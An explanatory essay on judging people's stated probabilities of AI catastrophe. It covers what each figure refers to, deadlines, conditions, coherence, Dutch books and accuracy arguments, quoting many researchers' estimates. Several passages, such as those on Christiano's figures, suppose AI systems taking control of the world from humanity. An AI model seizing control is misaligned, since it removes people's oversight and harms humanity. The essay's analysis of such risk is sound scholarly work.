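# Grounds for criticizing a stated probability of AI catastrophe

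## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe is, and why no outcome will grade it

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or a comparably severe, permanent loss for humanity. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term started in the late 2000s as a joke among rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning under uncertainty. It spread in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about AI's dangers.

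People's figures vary widely. On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% (quoted in Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anybody who estimates such a probability is making "a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

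TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, from April 2024, lists more extreme estimates, with Yann LeCun, then at Meta, below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, at 99.999999%. On the podcast episode Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asked Yampolskiy whether 99.99% within a hundred years was right or whether some nines were missing, and he answered, "Keep adding nines." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives 0%, according to the Cosmos Institute. A participant in an online discussion among effective altruists put the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next ten years at about one in ten million, reasoning that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years and that humans are much hardier than most.

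### Credences, odds and the rules of probability

These are all credences, meaning degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. If you say there is a 50% chance that this afternoon's meeting will be a waste of time, you are reporting how confident you feel given the agenda and who is coming, not a figure from a table of past meetings. The Cosmos Institute's essay contrasts this with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but a p(doom) isn't calculated from records like these.

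Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If a bus runs late one day in five, its chance of being late is 20% and the odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4. Hubinger's 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Converting to odds is most useful near 0% and 100%, where large differences in odds look small as percentages. For example, 99.99% is odds of 9,999 to 1, while 99.999999% is odds of nearly a hundred million to 1.

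A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. Suppose a traveller thinks the first train has a 20% chance of running late, and that if it does, there is a 50% chance of missing the connection. The 50% is conditional. The chance that the train is late and the traveller misses the connection is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Readers can easily confuse these two kinds of probability in discussions of AI, because some people state the risk assuming that somebody builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and others state it without that assumption.

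A set of credences is coherent if it obeys a few rules. A credence cannot be below 0 or above 1. Your credences in a thing and in its opposite must add up to 1. If two things cannot both happen, the chance of one or the other is the sum of their chances. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, as with the trains. Someone who gives 30% to rain on Saturday's picnic must therefore give 70% to no rain, and can give at most 30% to rain with thunder, because any rain with thunder counts as rain. Likewise, the effective altruist's one in ten million covers extinction from any cause, so that person cannot coherently give a higher probability to extinction by AI over the same ten years.

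### Waiting for the outcome

Weather forecasters also state credences, and people routinely grade them. Harford describes how Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting for decades, dealt with vague forecasts by tying them to something measurable, then setting a deadline and waiting. A single outcome shows very little, because a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain has not made a mistake whether it rains or stays dry. But it should rain on about 30% of several hundred days with that forecast. A forecaster who passes that check at every level of confidence is well calibrated.

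The Cosmos Institute's essay argues that no outcome could show a p(doom) of 30% to be wrong. The same is true of any single credence other than 0 or 1. But unlike daily forecasts, which can be checked together over several hundred days, p(doom) will never have a second case to check.

If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to compare forecasts. Some catastrophes short of extinction would leave survivors, but they would presumably have more urgent concerns. In practice, forecasts will be scored only if no catastrophe happens, and that outcome is compatible with both a 1% and a 60% probability of catastrophe. Someone who said 1% gave it a probability of 0.99, and someone who said 60% gave it 0.40, so it favours the lower figure by about 2.5 to 1. That is slightly stronger evidence than one toss landing heads gives that a coin has two heads rather than being fair.

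The near-certain figures are an exception. If people are still around in a hundred years, a forecaster who said 99.99% will have given that outcome one chance in ten thousand, which would come close to refuting the forecast. But that evidence would come too late to guide decisions about AI. Even Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, and governments and companies have to decide what to do well before then.

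Because forecasters can collect points only if humanity survives, platforms that keep score also give them an incentive to understate the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. It also quotes the caveat that forecasters can safely predict survival because "points won't matter if everybody dies". A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would maximise their points by answering 0%.

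Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast harms from AI on a scale that rises from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. Harford points out that people can observe the smaller losses, which may carry information about the larger ones. This kind of extrapolation works well for asteroids, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as impact energy rises. Data from nuclear weapons tests then help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin world agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent curve running from AI accidents that kill a thousand people to AI that takes control from humanity. Observed small losses would be evidence,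 but how far to extrapolate from them would again be a matter of judgement.

### Track records on other questions

When people can't grade a single forecast, they usually grade the forecaster instead. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in tournaments of short-term forecasting, have earned some trust this way because events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. One might therefore ask them about AI.

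One reason is that forecasting skill may not carry over to a different kind of event. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. This shouldn't make anyone more worried about aliens, because the forecaster built that record on many similar events with quick feedback, and alien landings offer neither. AI catastrophe is less far-fetched, but it is about as different from anything a forecaster could have practised on.

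Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a difficulty that would remain even if skill did carry over. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows and states each true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. How many forecasts would each have to make before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G?

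The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster put on what happened. It is 0 if they said 100%, about −0.01 if they said 99%, and about −4.6 if they said 1%. F and G differ only on questions with a true probability under 1%, which make up one question in a hundred. On those, G's average penalty is on the order of 0.01 points, since G is off by less than one percentage point. Averaged over all questions, G's shortfall is on the order of 0.01 × 0.01, or one ten-thousandth of a point per question.

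Chance variation hides a gap that small. Scores on individual questions have a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N questions has a standard error of roughly √(0.1/N). Getting that error well below one ten-thousandth takes about a hundred million questions. The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is even less sensitive here and requires about a trillion.

These are orders of magnitude, and with the constants included, the first count, for the logarithmic score, rises to about two billion. The set-up matters much more than the constants, though. Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G answer different questions, which leaves all the random variation in outcomes in the comparison. If both answer the same questions, they score identically on 99 in every 100, most of that variation cancels, and about a hundred thousand questions are enough. If the questions are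 all about rare events, with true probabilities under 1%, roughly a thousand suffice. Gross exaggeration shows up with even fewer. Somebody who gives a 1% probability to each of three hundred independent one-in-a-million risks will almost certainly see none of them happen, though by that person's own figures the chance of seeing none was only 5%.

The conclusion that overestimated tail risks are "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong. The calculation does show that an ordinary record, built on elections and ceasefires, contains almost no information about how a forecaster handles a one-in-a-million risk. A record compiled specifically from forecasts of rare events could reveal that a forecaster habitually misjudges small probabilities, but it could not show that the forecaster knows anything about AI.

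To avoid the long wait for outcomes, researchers have tried paying forecasters for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Reciprocal scoring has done as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies, but forecasters there had evidence that could lead them all towards the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that where evidence is thin, forecasters may converge on whatever number is already in circulation.

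### What a criticism has to do

The Cosmos Institute's essay describes a hypothetical roomful of cardiologists who, given the same scans and patient history, put the probability of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. At least some of them have made a mistake. Much the same is true of LeCun and Yampolskiy, if they mean the same event. But their disagreement doesn't show which of them is mistaken, and neither has reason to change his estimate merely because a critic prefers another number.

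A legitimate criticism has to point to a fault that someone can show now and that the forecaster has reason to accept. People who state a probability commit themselves to following the rules of probability. They also hold credences about other things, some of which bear on the risk of catastrophe, and most of them cite evidence and give reasons. A critic can check the stated probability against any of these without knowing the true risk or waiting until 2100.

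The opposing claim is that none of this helps, because a p(doom) has no data or tested model behind it, so any number is as good as any other. Shendruk (2026) gives the popular version in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign".

A critic can ask which event the forecaster means, and whether the figure is consistent with the forecaster's other probabilities and with their answers when the same question is worded differently. The critic can also ask whether the forecaster could have foreseen a change of mind, and what evidence they left out. If the forecaster multiplied the probabilities of a chain of steps, the critic can check each step. Other grounds for criticism are whether the figure is too close to 0% or 100%, whether it has too many digits, whether the forecaster holds it too firmly or too loosely, and whether it matches the reasons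 given for it.

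## Which event the number is about

Before critics can call Hubinger's 10% too high or LeCun's 0.01% too low, they need to know what each number is a probability of. They can find out by writing each number out as a full sentence. The sentence should include a deadline and the outcome, such as everybody dying or AI taking control of the world. It should also include any condition, such as somebody building superintelligence or governments doing nothing about the risk, and make clear whether the number is the forecaster's own impression or has been adjusted for what other people think.

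In the blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) uses "the probability of x-risk" to mean the probability of extinction by AI, excluding other causes. He then calculates that lowering this probability by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is 0.1% of about eight billion people, so the calculation works only if the event is everyone's death. If the event also covered futures in which AI runs the world and most people live on, the same reduction would save fewer lives.

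*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements by prominent researchers, some of whom were answering quite different questions. Here are four of the statements, with Hubinger's for comparison.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind (2011) | 5% to 50% | Human extinction | A year after roughly human-level AI |
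| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind (2023) | About 20% | Her own death from AI | 2100 |
| Paul Christiano, then of the Alignment Research Center (2023) | 20% | Death of most humans | Ten years after powerful AI |
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI (2024) | 50% | AI wiping everyone out | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | Over 10% | Death of all humans | 2036 |

Krakovna's estimate is for the oddest event, her own death from AI before 2100, which is what an interviewer asked her about. That would include a fatal crash in a self-driving car but not the extinction of humanity in 2101.

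### Dying and losing control

Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on getting AI systems to do what people intend, published several probabilities in April 2023 because people often asked him for one. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems that don't share our values end up governing the world. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period.

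These figures overlap. The 46% consists of 22% for takeover, 9% for most humans dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for ruining the future by other means, such as a permanent dystopia. The 20% consists of 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover plus the same 9%. So Christiano thought that most people would survive the ten years in about half of takeovers. Within a week, a newspaper headline said he gave a 50% chance of "doom". A reader who took that to mean extinction would have greatly overestimated his figure, since everyone dying cannot be likelier than most people dying, which he put at 20%.

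Hinton has given the same probability range for different outcomes. In 2025 he said there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over", according to TechSpot. In October 2026 he gave that range for human extinction within the next few decades, in a Guardian interview covered in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The 50-50 chance that BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported was for AI outsmarting humanity, which might happen without any catastrophe.

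A 2026 essay on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, calls p(doom) "a dumb meme", partly because of this vagueness. Its author has met people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but would keep a few thousand humans alive for science, and who therefore give a p(doom) of about 0%. Adding a phrase like "or similarly bad outcomes" doesn't help much. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes would be similarly bad. "Permanent loss" is also vague.

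A person's own estimate can change when they separate the outcomes. One forum user gave an 80% chance of doom within fifty years, and a week later gave 20% to 40%. The user was no more optimistic about AI, but the first figure covered every outcome they would hate, while the second covered only humanity being wiped out.

### The deadline

Hubinger said "within the next decade". Shendruk quotes him correctly but then restates this as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%, and less if the danger grows as AI improves.

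The confusion is easy to understand, because Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, had talked about the end of this decade. The AI critic Gary Marcus was answering Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), where he denies that it will happen by 2030. Someone could coherently agree with both Marcus and Hubinger by giving 1% by 2030 and 12% by 2036.

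The expected date of a catastrophe can also change. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to think the catastrophe might come in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less (凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近*, 2026). If an old estimate covers the next twenty years and a new one covers the next ten, the same probability can express very different levels of alarm.

### The condition

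Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, on the condition that somebody creates superintelligence. The unconditional figure is the conditional one multiplied by the probability of the condition, plus whatever risk remains if the condition fails. Suppose two people both accept Irving's 50% and think AI short of superintelligence carries no such risk. If one thinks there is a 90% chance of superintelligence by 2050, their p(doom) for that date is 45%. If the other thinks the chance is 10%, theirs is 5%, even though they agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. A participant in the XPT wrote that arguing there about a well-defined p(doom) was frustrating, but revealed that the main disagreement was over whether AI would be transformative this century.

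A question can also contain an unstated condition. One survey asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. One respondent answered 50% but explained that this included worlds in which nobody ever develops advanced AI and humanity misses out on its benefits. The respondent's answer on a narrower reading was about 15%.

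Conditions about policy are harder to define. Christiano's 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build takes account of the efforts people will make to prevent one. Without those efforts, he said, it would be more like 50%. A commenter put the risk above 95% if governance were absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano thought the gap pointed to a real disagreement. But the commenter was assuming something stronger, that whatever people tried had proved insufficient, which comes close to assuming the catastrophe. Christiano also doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning, because companies' voluntary precautions are hard to separate from regulation.

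His more recent statement is also conditional. In September 2026, on joining OpenAI's board, he wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if it is built "without more robust alignment", Axios reports. This might not be a big jump from 22%. If "expect" means a probability of 60%, say, the statement is consistent with an unconditional 22% as long as he thought the chance of anyone building superintelligence that way was no higher than about 37%.

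### Own impression or adjusted view

In a 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was over 50%. He said he doesn't give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10% to 20% was plausible once he allowed for the opinions of everybody he knew. The two figures are consistent because only the lower one takes those opinions into account. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the higher one, describing it as his personal estimate. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, also changes the outcome from existential risk to AI "killing everyone on the planet", which it says Hinton puts at over 50%.

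Which number to use depends on the purpose. If Hinton were deciding how to vote on an AI law, he would presumably want the adjusted one, since other people's opinions are evidence. But someone averaging the views of many experts would want Hinton's own impression. The "dumb meme" essay explains why with a jar of beans. One person guesses 1,000. An expert is about to write 5,000, sees the earlier guess and writes 3,000 instead. The average of the two independent guesses would have been 3,000, but the average of the written guesses is 2,000. The first guess has three quarters of the weight in that average because the expert had already taken it into account.

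The two kinds of number aren't always clearly distinct. A commenter on the essay objected that an adjusted view also draws on a person's own choice of reference classes (sets of past cases used as a starting point), such as what happened to the Neanderthals when they met modern humans, and the essay's author accepted this. So it is better for forecasters to say what they adjusted for than only that they adjusted.

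### LeCun's asteroid

In his best-known estimate, LeCun said that AI doom was less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, which TechRadar's list converted to "below 0.01%". PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt the development of the most powerful AI, ranks LeCun just below the superforecasters and above the yearly risk of a shark attack in its list of p(doom) figures. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun*, citing a different interview, records his estimate as "~0%" and his confidence as high.

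The 0.01% figure and the asteroid comparison are different claims. The last asteroid known to have caused a mass extinction hit about 66 million years ago. At one such impact per 66 million years, the chance in any given century is about 1 in 660,000, which is 66 times lower than 0.01%. The chance in any given decade is ten times lower still. If LeCun had no deadline in mind, the comparison doesn't imply a specific probability.

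LeCun has also called p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios, which is compatible with the asteroid remark but would allow a much higher figure. In October 2026 he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A person can have no concerns about a risk without giving it a credence of zero, as most people do with asteroids. A critic would need LeCun to name a probability before accusing him of claiming certainty.

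### Forecasting something we can influence

The "dumb meme" essay also objects that p(doom) is fatalistic. Its example is the probability that you will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. The author thinks the useful question is whether you want to say it, and that a forecast makes you a spectator of your own choice. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly calls it "defeatist" to give a single probability instead of several that each assume a different response from society.

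One commenter replied that the Zimbabwe question has a good answer, close to 0%, because they were alone at a keyboard with no reason to speak. The author agreed that people can have probabilities for things they control, but said that in such cases predicting amounts to choosing. That seems right. A student can avoid the difficulty by giving two probabilities of passing an exam, such as 90% with revision and 40% without. The student needs both to decide whether to revise. A single probability of passing depends on that decision, so it can't help the student make it.

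Hardly anyone is in the student's position with AI. A commenter guessed that making the best rather than the worst choice open to them would change the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. An individual can therefore forecast what humanity will do the way they would forecast an election in which they have one vote. The author answered that "we" are made up of many such individuals. That is a good reason to act, but people can still estimate how many others will act.

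The complaint that a single number hides the expected response is stronger. Someone who thinks the risk is 60% without a treaty against superintelligence and 5% with one, and who gives the treaty a 20% chance, has a p(doom) of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5%, or 49%. Somebody else may think the risk is 49% whatever governments do. The first person thinks a treaty would cut the risk by 55 percentage points and the second thinks it would make no difference, yet they would give an interviewer the same answer. A low number can mislead in the same way. The essay's author has met people whose p(doom) is low because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down, and a listener who hears only the number may conclude that slowing down is unnecessary.

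People with real power have a further problem, because stating a forecast can change the outcome. In the author's example, a husband tells his wife that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. She takes it as a sign of doubt and answers with 14%. Likewise, when the head of an AI company predicts that rivals won't slow down, the rivals may conclude that this company doesn't intend to. A conditional statement, such as "we would slow down if they did", avoids this.

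### What a missing detail proves

A probability stated without its event isn't necessarily wrong, and the forecaster can usually name the event in a sentence. Until they do, nobody can fairly call the number too high or too low. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends judging sooner, arguing that a figure under 1% from someone at an AI company probably means they don't know the arguments. But someone who took the question to be about extinction could give that figure while expecting AI to kill nearly everybody and leave a few thousand alive.

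Vague numbers still carry some information. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, commented on the essay that he would agree p(doom) was just a dumb meme if everyone's number were between 10% and 90%, but more than a third of his guests fall outside that range. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark had said over 90% and Ball under 0.1%. Differences in definition could account for some of a gap that wide, but probably not most of it.

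Hinton told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. If someone told you that a car had a 10% chance of rolling over, he said, you wouldn't get in. A listener can understand that point even if the 10% is fairly vague, but to check it against Hinton's other probabilities, they would need the whole sentence in which he gave it.

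## Incoherence with the forecaster's other probabilities

Once a p(doom) is fully specified, a critic can compare it with the same person's other probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that somebody builds advanced AI by 2050, a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if somebody does, and a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 overall. None of these numbers is strange by itself. But 20% of 70% is 14%, so she is treating a catastrophe involving advanced AI as more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. A critic needs no opinion about AI to show that at least one of her numbers has to change.

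### The relations a p(doom) must satisfy

Write A for "somebody builds advanced AI by 2050", C for "there is an AI catastrophe by 2050", and P for the forecaster's probability.

| Relation | Formula | A real figure |
|---|---|---|
| A later deadline cannot have a lower probability | P(catastrophe by 2036) ≤ P(catastrophe by 2050) | Someone who shares Hubinger's 10% for 2036 must give at least 10% for 2100 |
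| A special case cannot be likelier than the general one | P(A and C) ≤ P(C) | Christiano's 11% for most people dying because of an AI takeover is below his 22% for a takeover, as it has to be |
| The law of total probability | P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A) | Someone who accepts Irving's 50% given superintelligence, and puts the overall risk at 10%, can give superintelligence a chance of at most 20% |

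The deadline rule follows from the rule about special cases, since any catastrophe that happens by 2036 has also happened by 2050. These rules apply to probabilities that a person holds at the same time. Someone who today gives a 12% probability of catastrophe by 2050 may well give a lower one in 2036 if no catastrophe has happened.

By the law of total probability, the overall probability of catastrophe is a weighted average of the risk with superintelligence and the risk without it, so it has to lie between them. A person who gives 30% with superintelligence and 2% without it can't coherently give 40% or 1% overall, however likely they think superintelligence is.

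For the forecaster, the law of total probability gives P(C) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3x = 0.14 + 0.3x, where x is the probability of catastrophe if nobody builds advanced AI by 2050. For the total to equal her 10%, x would have to be about −13%.

### How much room coherence leaves

Suppose the forecaster keeps her 70% probability that someone builds advanced AI and her 20% probability of catastrophe if they do. Her p(doom) can then coherently be anything from 14% to 44%, depending on how likely she thinks catastrophe is without advanced AI. The top of that range requires catastrophe to be certain if nobody builds advanced AI, which is coherent but a very odd thing to believe. If she thinks catastrophe without advanced AI is at most 5% likely, her p(doom) must be between 14% and 15.5% (0.14 + 0.3 × 0.05).

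Such ranges follow from a general result that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called the Fundamental Theorem of Probability. If a person's existing probabilities are coherent, the values they can coherently give to any further event form an unbroken interval, endpoints included, which may be as wide as 0 to 1 or as narrow as a point. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, traces the problem to the nineteenth-century logician George Boole, who wanted to find the probability of an event from the probabilities of other events connected with it.

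Lad, Dickey and Rahman, in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, turned the theorem into a linear programme, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints. Here the unknowns are the probabilities of four combinations: advanced AI with or without catastrophe, and no advanced AI with or without catastrophe. None can be negative, and they must add up to 100%. The forecaster's 70% and 20% fix advanced AI with catastrophe at 14% and advanced AI without catastrophe at 56%, which leaves 30% to divide between the two combinations without advanced AI. If all of it goes to "no catastrophe", the total probability of catastrophe is 14%, and if all of it goes to "catastrophe", the total is 44%. Lad and colleagues also extended the theorem to accept upper and lower bounds as inputs, so the forecaster can use "at most 5%" without naming an exact figure.

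A critic can do the same with real statements. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* quotes Colbourn, who is very worried about AI, as saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) is "0-5 years away" and that p(doom) given AGI is about 90%. If "0-5 years away" means a probability of at least 80%, his p(doom) must be at least 72%.

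A forecaster who has stated only a p(doom) can't fail a test of coherence, because any number between 0 and 1 is coherent by itself. So a critic often has to start by asking for more of the forecaster's probabilities.

### The betting argument

De Finetti and the British philosopher Frank Ramsey both used imagined bets to explain what is wrong with incoherence. If the forecaster's credence in catastrophe is 10%, she should consider £10 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if catastrophe happens, whether she is buying or selling. A conditional credence sets the fair price of a bet that is cancelled and refunded if the condition isn't met.

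An opponent who knows nothing about AI can now offer her three deals at her own prices:

- She pays £20 for a ticket that pays £100 if there is a catastrophe. If nobody builds advanced AI, she gets her £20 back.
- She pays £14 for a ticket that pays £20 if somebody builds advanced AI.
- She receives £10 for a ticket on which she must pay £100 if there is a catastrophe.

Her gains and losses in pounds are as follows.

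| What happens by 2050 | Refundable catastrophe ticket | Advanced AI ticket | Ticket she sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI and catastrophe | +80 | +6 | −90 | −4 |
| Advanced AI, no catastrophe | −20 | +6 | +10 | −4 |
| Neither | 0 | −14 | +10 | −4 |
| Catastrophe without advanced AI | 0 | −14 | −90 | −104 |

She loses at least £4 on a £100 ticket, or 0.04 per unit staked on catastrophe, however things turn out. Her two purchases together amount to paying £14 for a ticket on catastrophe with advanced AI. She has then sold, for £10, a ticket on any AI catastrophe, which pays out whenever the £14 ticket does.

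Ramsey wrote that someone with incoherent degrees of belief could have "a book made against him by a cunning better" (quoted in *The Next Swan*, an essay on his philosophy). Such a set of bets is now called a Dutch book. Ramsey made the point only in passing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, this has caused much debate about what he meant to show. In 1931, de Finetti proved that an opponent can make a Dutch book against someone if and only if that person's probabilities are incoherent.

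### Nobody can collect on doom

The obvious objection is that these bets make no sense when the event is the end of the world. A ticket that pays £100 after everyone has died is worthless, so the forecaster wouldn't pay £20 for one even if she were sure of catastrophe. She would gladly sell one for £1, since she would never have to pay out. The objection still holds in the first row of the table, where the two payments of £100 cancel out, because she would never have agreed to those prices.

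The economist Bryan Caplan's partial answer is to have the optimist pay first, so that the pessimist gets to spend the money either way. In 2017 he paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a larger bet, in which Caplan paid $250 to a second pessimist, who will owe him $500 on the same date.

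Prepayment makes the bet possible, but the price doesn't measure anybody's credence. Caplan (2017) described the first bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles by 2030. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Yudkowsky explained there that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016 and hoped to exploit Caplan's unbroken winning record by getting him to bet on survival. He added that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the date.

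Caplan also thinks people who expect doom should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post, gives several reasons why they might not. The main practical reason is timing. If someone bets on a catastrophe by 2030 and it comes two years later, they lose the bet and still die in the catastrophe. A commenter argued that even if there were a 95% chance of the universe disappearing overnight, you would plan for the other 5%, in which you would want your retirement savings. A critic therefore can't call someone with a p(doom) of 95% incoherent for having a pension.

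The objection shows that a p(doom) is not a betting price. It is weaker against the idea that incoherence is a fault, because people use credences for much more than betting. Ramsey's example was a traveller at a crossroads, whose confidence about the right road determines how far he will go out of his way to ask. Suppose a government asks the forecaster to choose between two equally expensive safety programmes. One would prevent every AI catastrophe, and the other only those that involve advanced AI. By her figures, the first removes a 10% risk and the second a 14% risk, so she should recommend the second, even though it does less. That would be a mistake even if nobody could collect on a bet after doom.

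Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, compares incoherence to a logical error without appealing to money. Someone who believes a claim, but disbelieves that either it or another claim is true, has plainly made a mistake. Being more confident in the first claim than in the claim that at least one of the two is true seems to be a milder form of the same mistake. The forecaster has done this by giving a higher probability to an AI catastrophe that comes with advanced AI than to an AI catastrophe that comes with or without it.

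### The accuracy argument

In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce gave an argument for coherence that doesn't involve bets. It assumes that credences should be close to the truth. The ideal credence is 1 in something true and 0 in something false, and a person's inaccuracy is the distance between their credences and these ideals. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens.

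The Brier score can measure this distance. The forecaster gives 14% to catastrophe with advanced AI and 10% to catastrophe overall, which can be compared with a coherent alternative that gives 12% to both. If the catastrophe comes with advanced AI, both statements are true, and her penalty is (1 − 0.14)² + (1 − 0.10)², where lower is better.

| What happens by 2050 | Penalty for 14% and 10% | Penalty for 12% and 12% |
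|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with advanced AI | 1.5496 | 1.5488 |
| Catastrophe without advanced AI | 0.8296 | 0.7888 |
| No catastrophe | 0.0296 | 0.0288 |

The alternative does better in every row, although in two of them by only 0.0008. Her 70% for advanced AI can stay the same in both sets, so it doesn't affect the comparison. She can know today that 12% and 12% would be closer to the truth whatever happens.

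The theorem holds for any continuous measure of accuracy that is "strictly proper", not only for squared error. A measure is strictly proper if a person with coherent credences always expects to score best by keeping them. For each incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate under such a measure in every possible outcome, and no set beats a coherent one in that way. De Finetti had already proved a version for squared penalties. Konek points out in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that de Finetti thought of the penalties as practical losses, something like losing lottery tickets. Joyce reinterpreted them as distance from the truth, which matters even to someone with nothing practical at stake.

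The argument depends on the forecaster's credences having no influence on the outcome, which may not be true of every p(doom). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a mind reader who makes something happen if you give it 80% and its opposite 10%. If you hold any other credences, the mind reader arranges the outcome so that you score badly. The incoherent pair is then the most accurate one available, and philosophers disagree about what to conclude. The head of an AI company is in a slightly similar position, because their forecast may affect what rivals do. Most people who state a p(doom) have no such influence, so the argument applies to them.

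### Degrees of incoherence

The tests so far are pass-or-fail, so someone whose probabilities are off by one percentage point because of rounding fails along with someone who gives 90% to extinction and 90% to survival. It would be useful to know how badly a person has failed, but the size of the guaranteed loss can't measure this because it grows with the stakes. With the same credences, the forecaster loses £4 on £100 tickets and £400 on £10,000 tickets.

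Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, solved this by dividing the sure loss by the money tied up in the bets. Each side has to set aside enough to cover its worst case on each bet. The forecaster sets aside £20, £14 and £90, a total of £124, so her rate of loss is 4/124, or about 3.2%. Her opponent sets aside £80, £6 and £10, a total of £96, for a rate of profit of about 4.2%. Another version divides by the total size of the tickets, £220 here, and gives 1.8%. No other combination of bets at her prices gives the opponent a higher rate on any of these measures.

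Konek discusses a man who gives a 20% chance to a coin landing heads and 20% to tails. An opponent can buy a £1 ticket on each outcome from him for 40p in total and is certain to receive £1. The man loses 60p on £2 of tickets, or 30%, so the forecaster's guaranteed loss of 1.8% is small by comparison.

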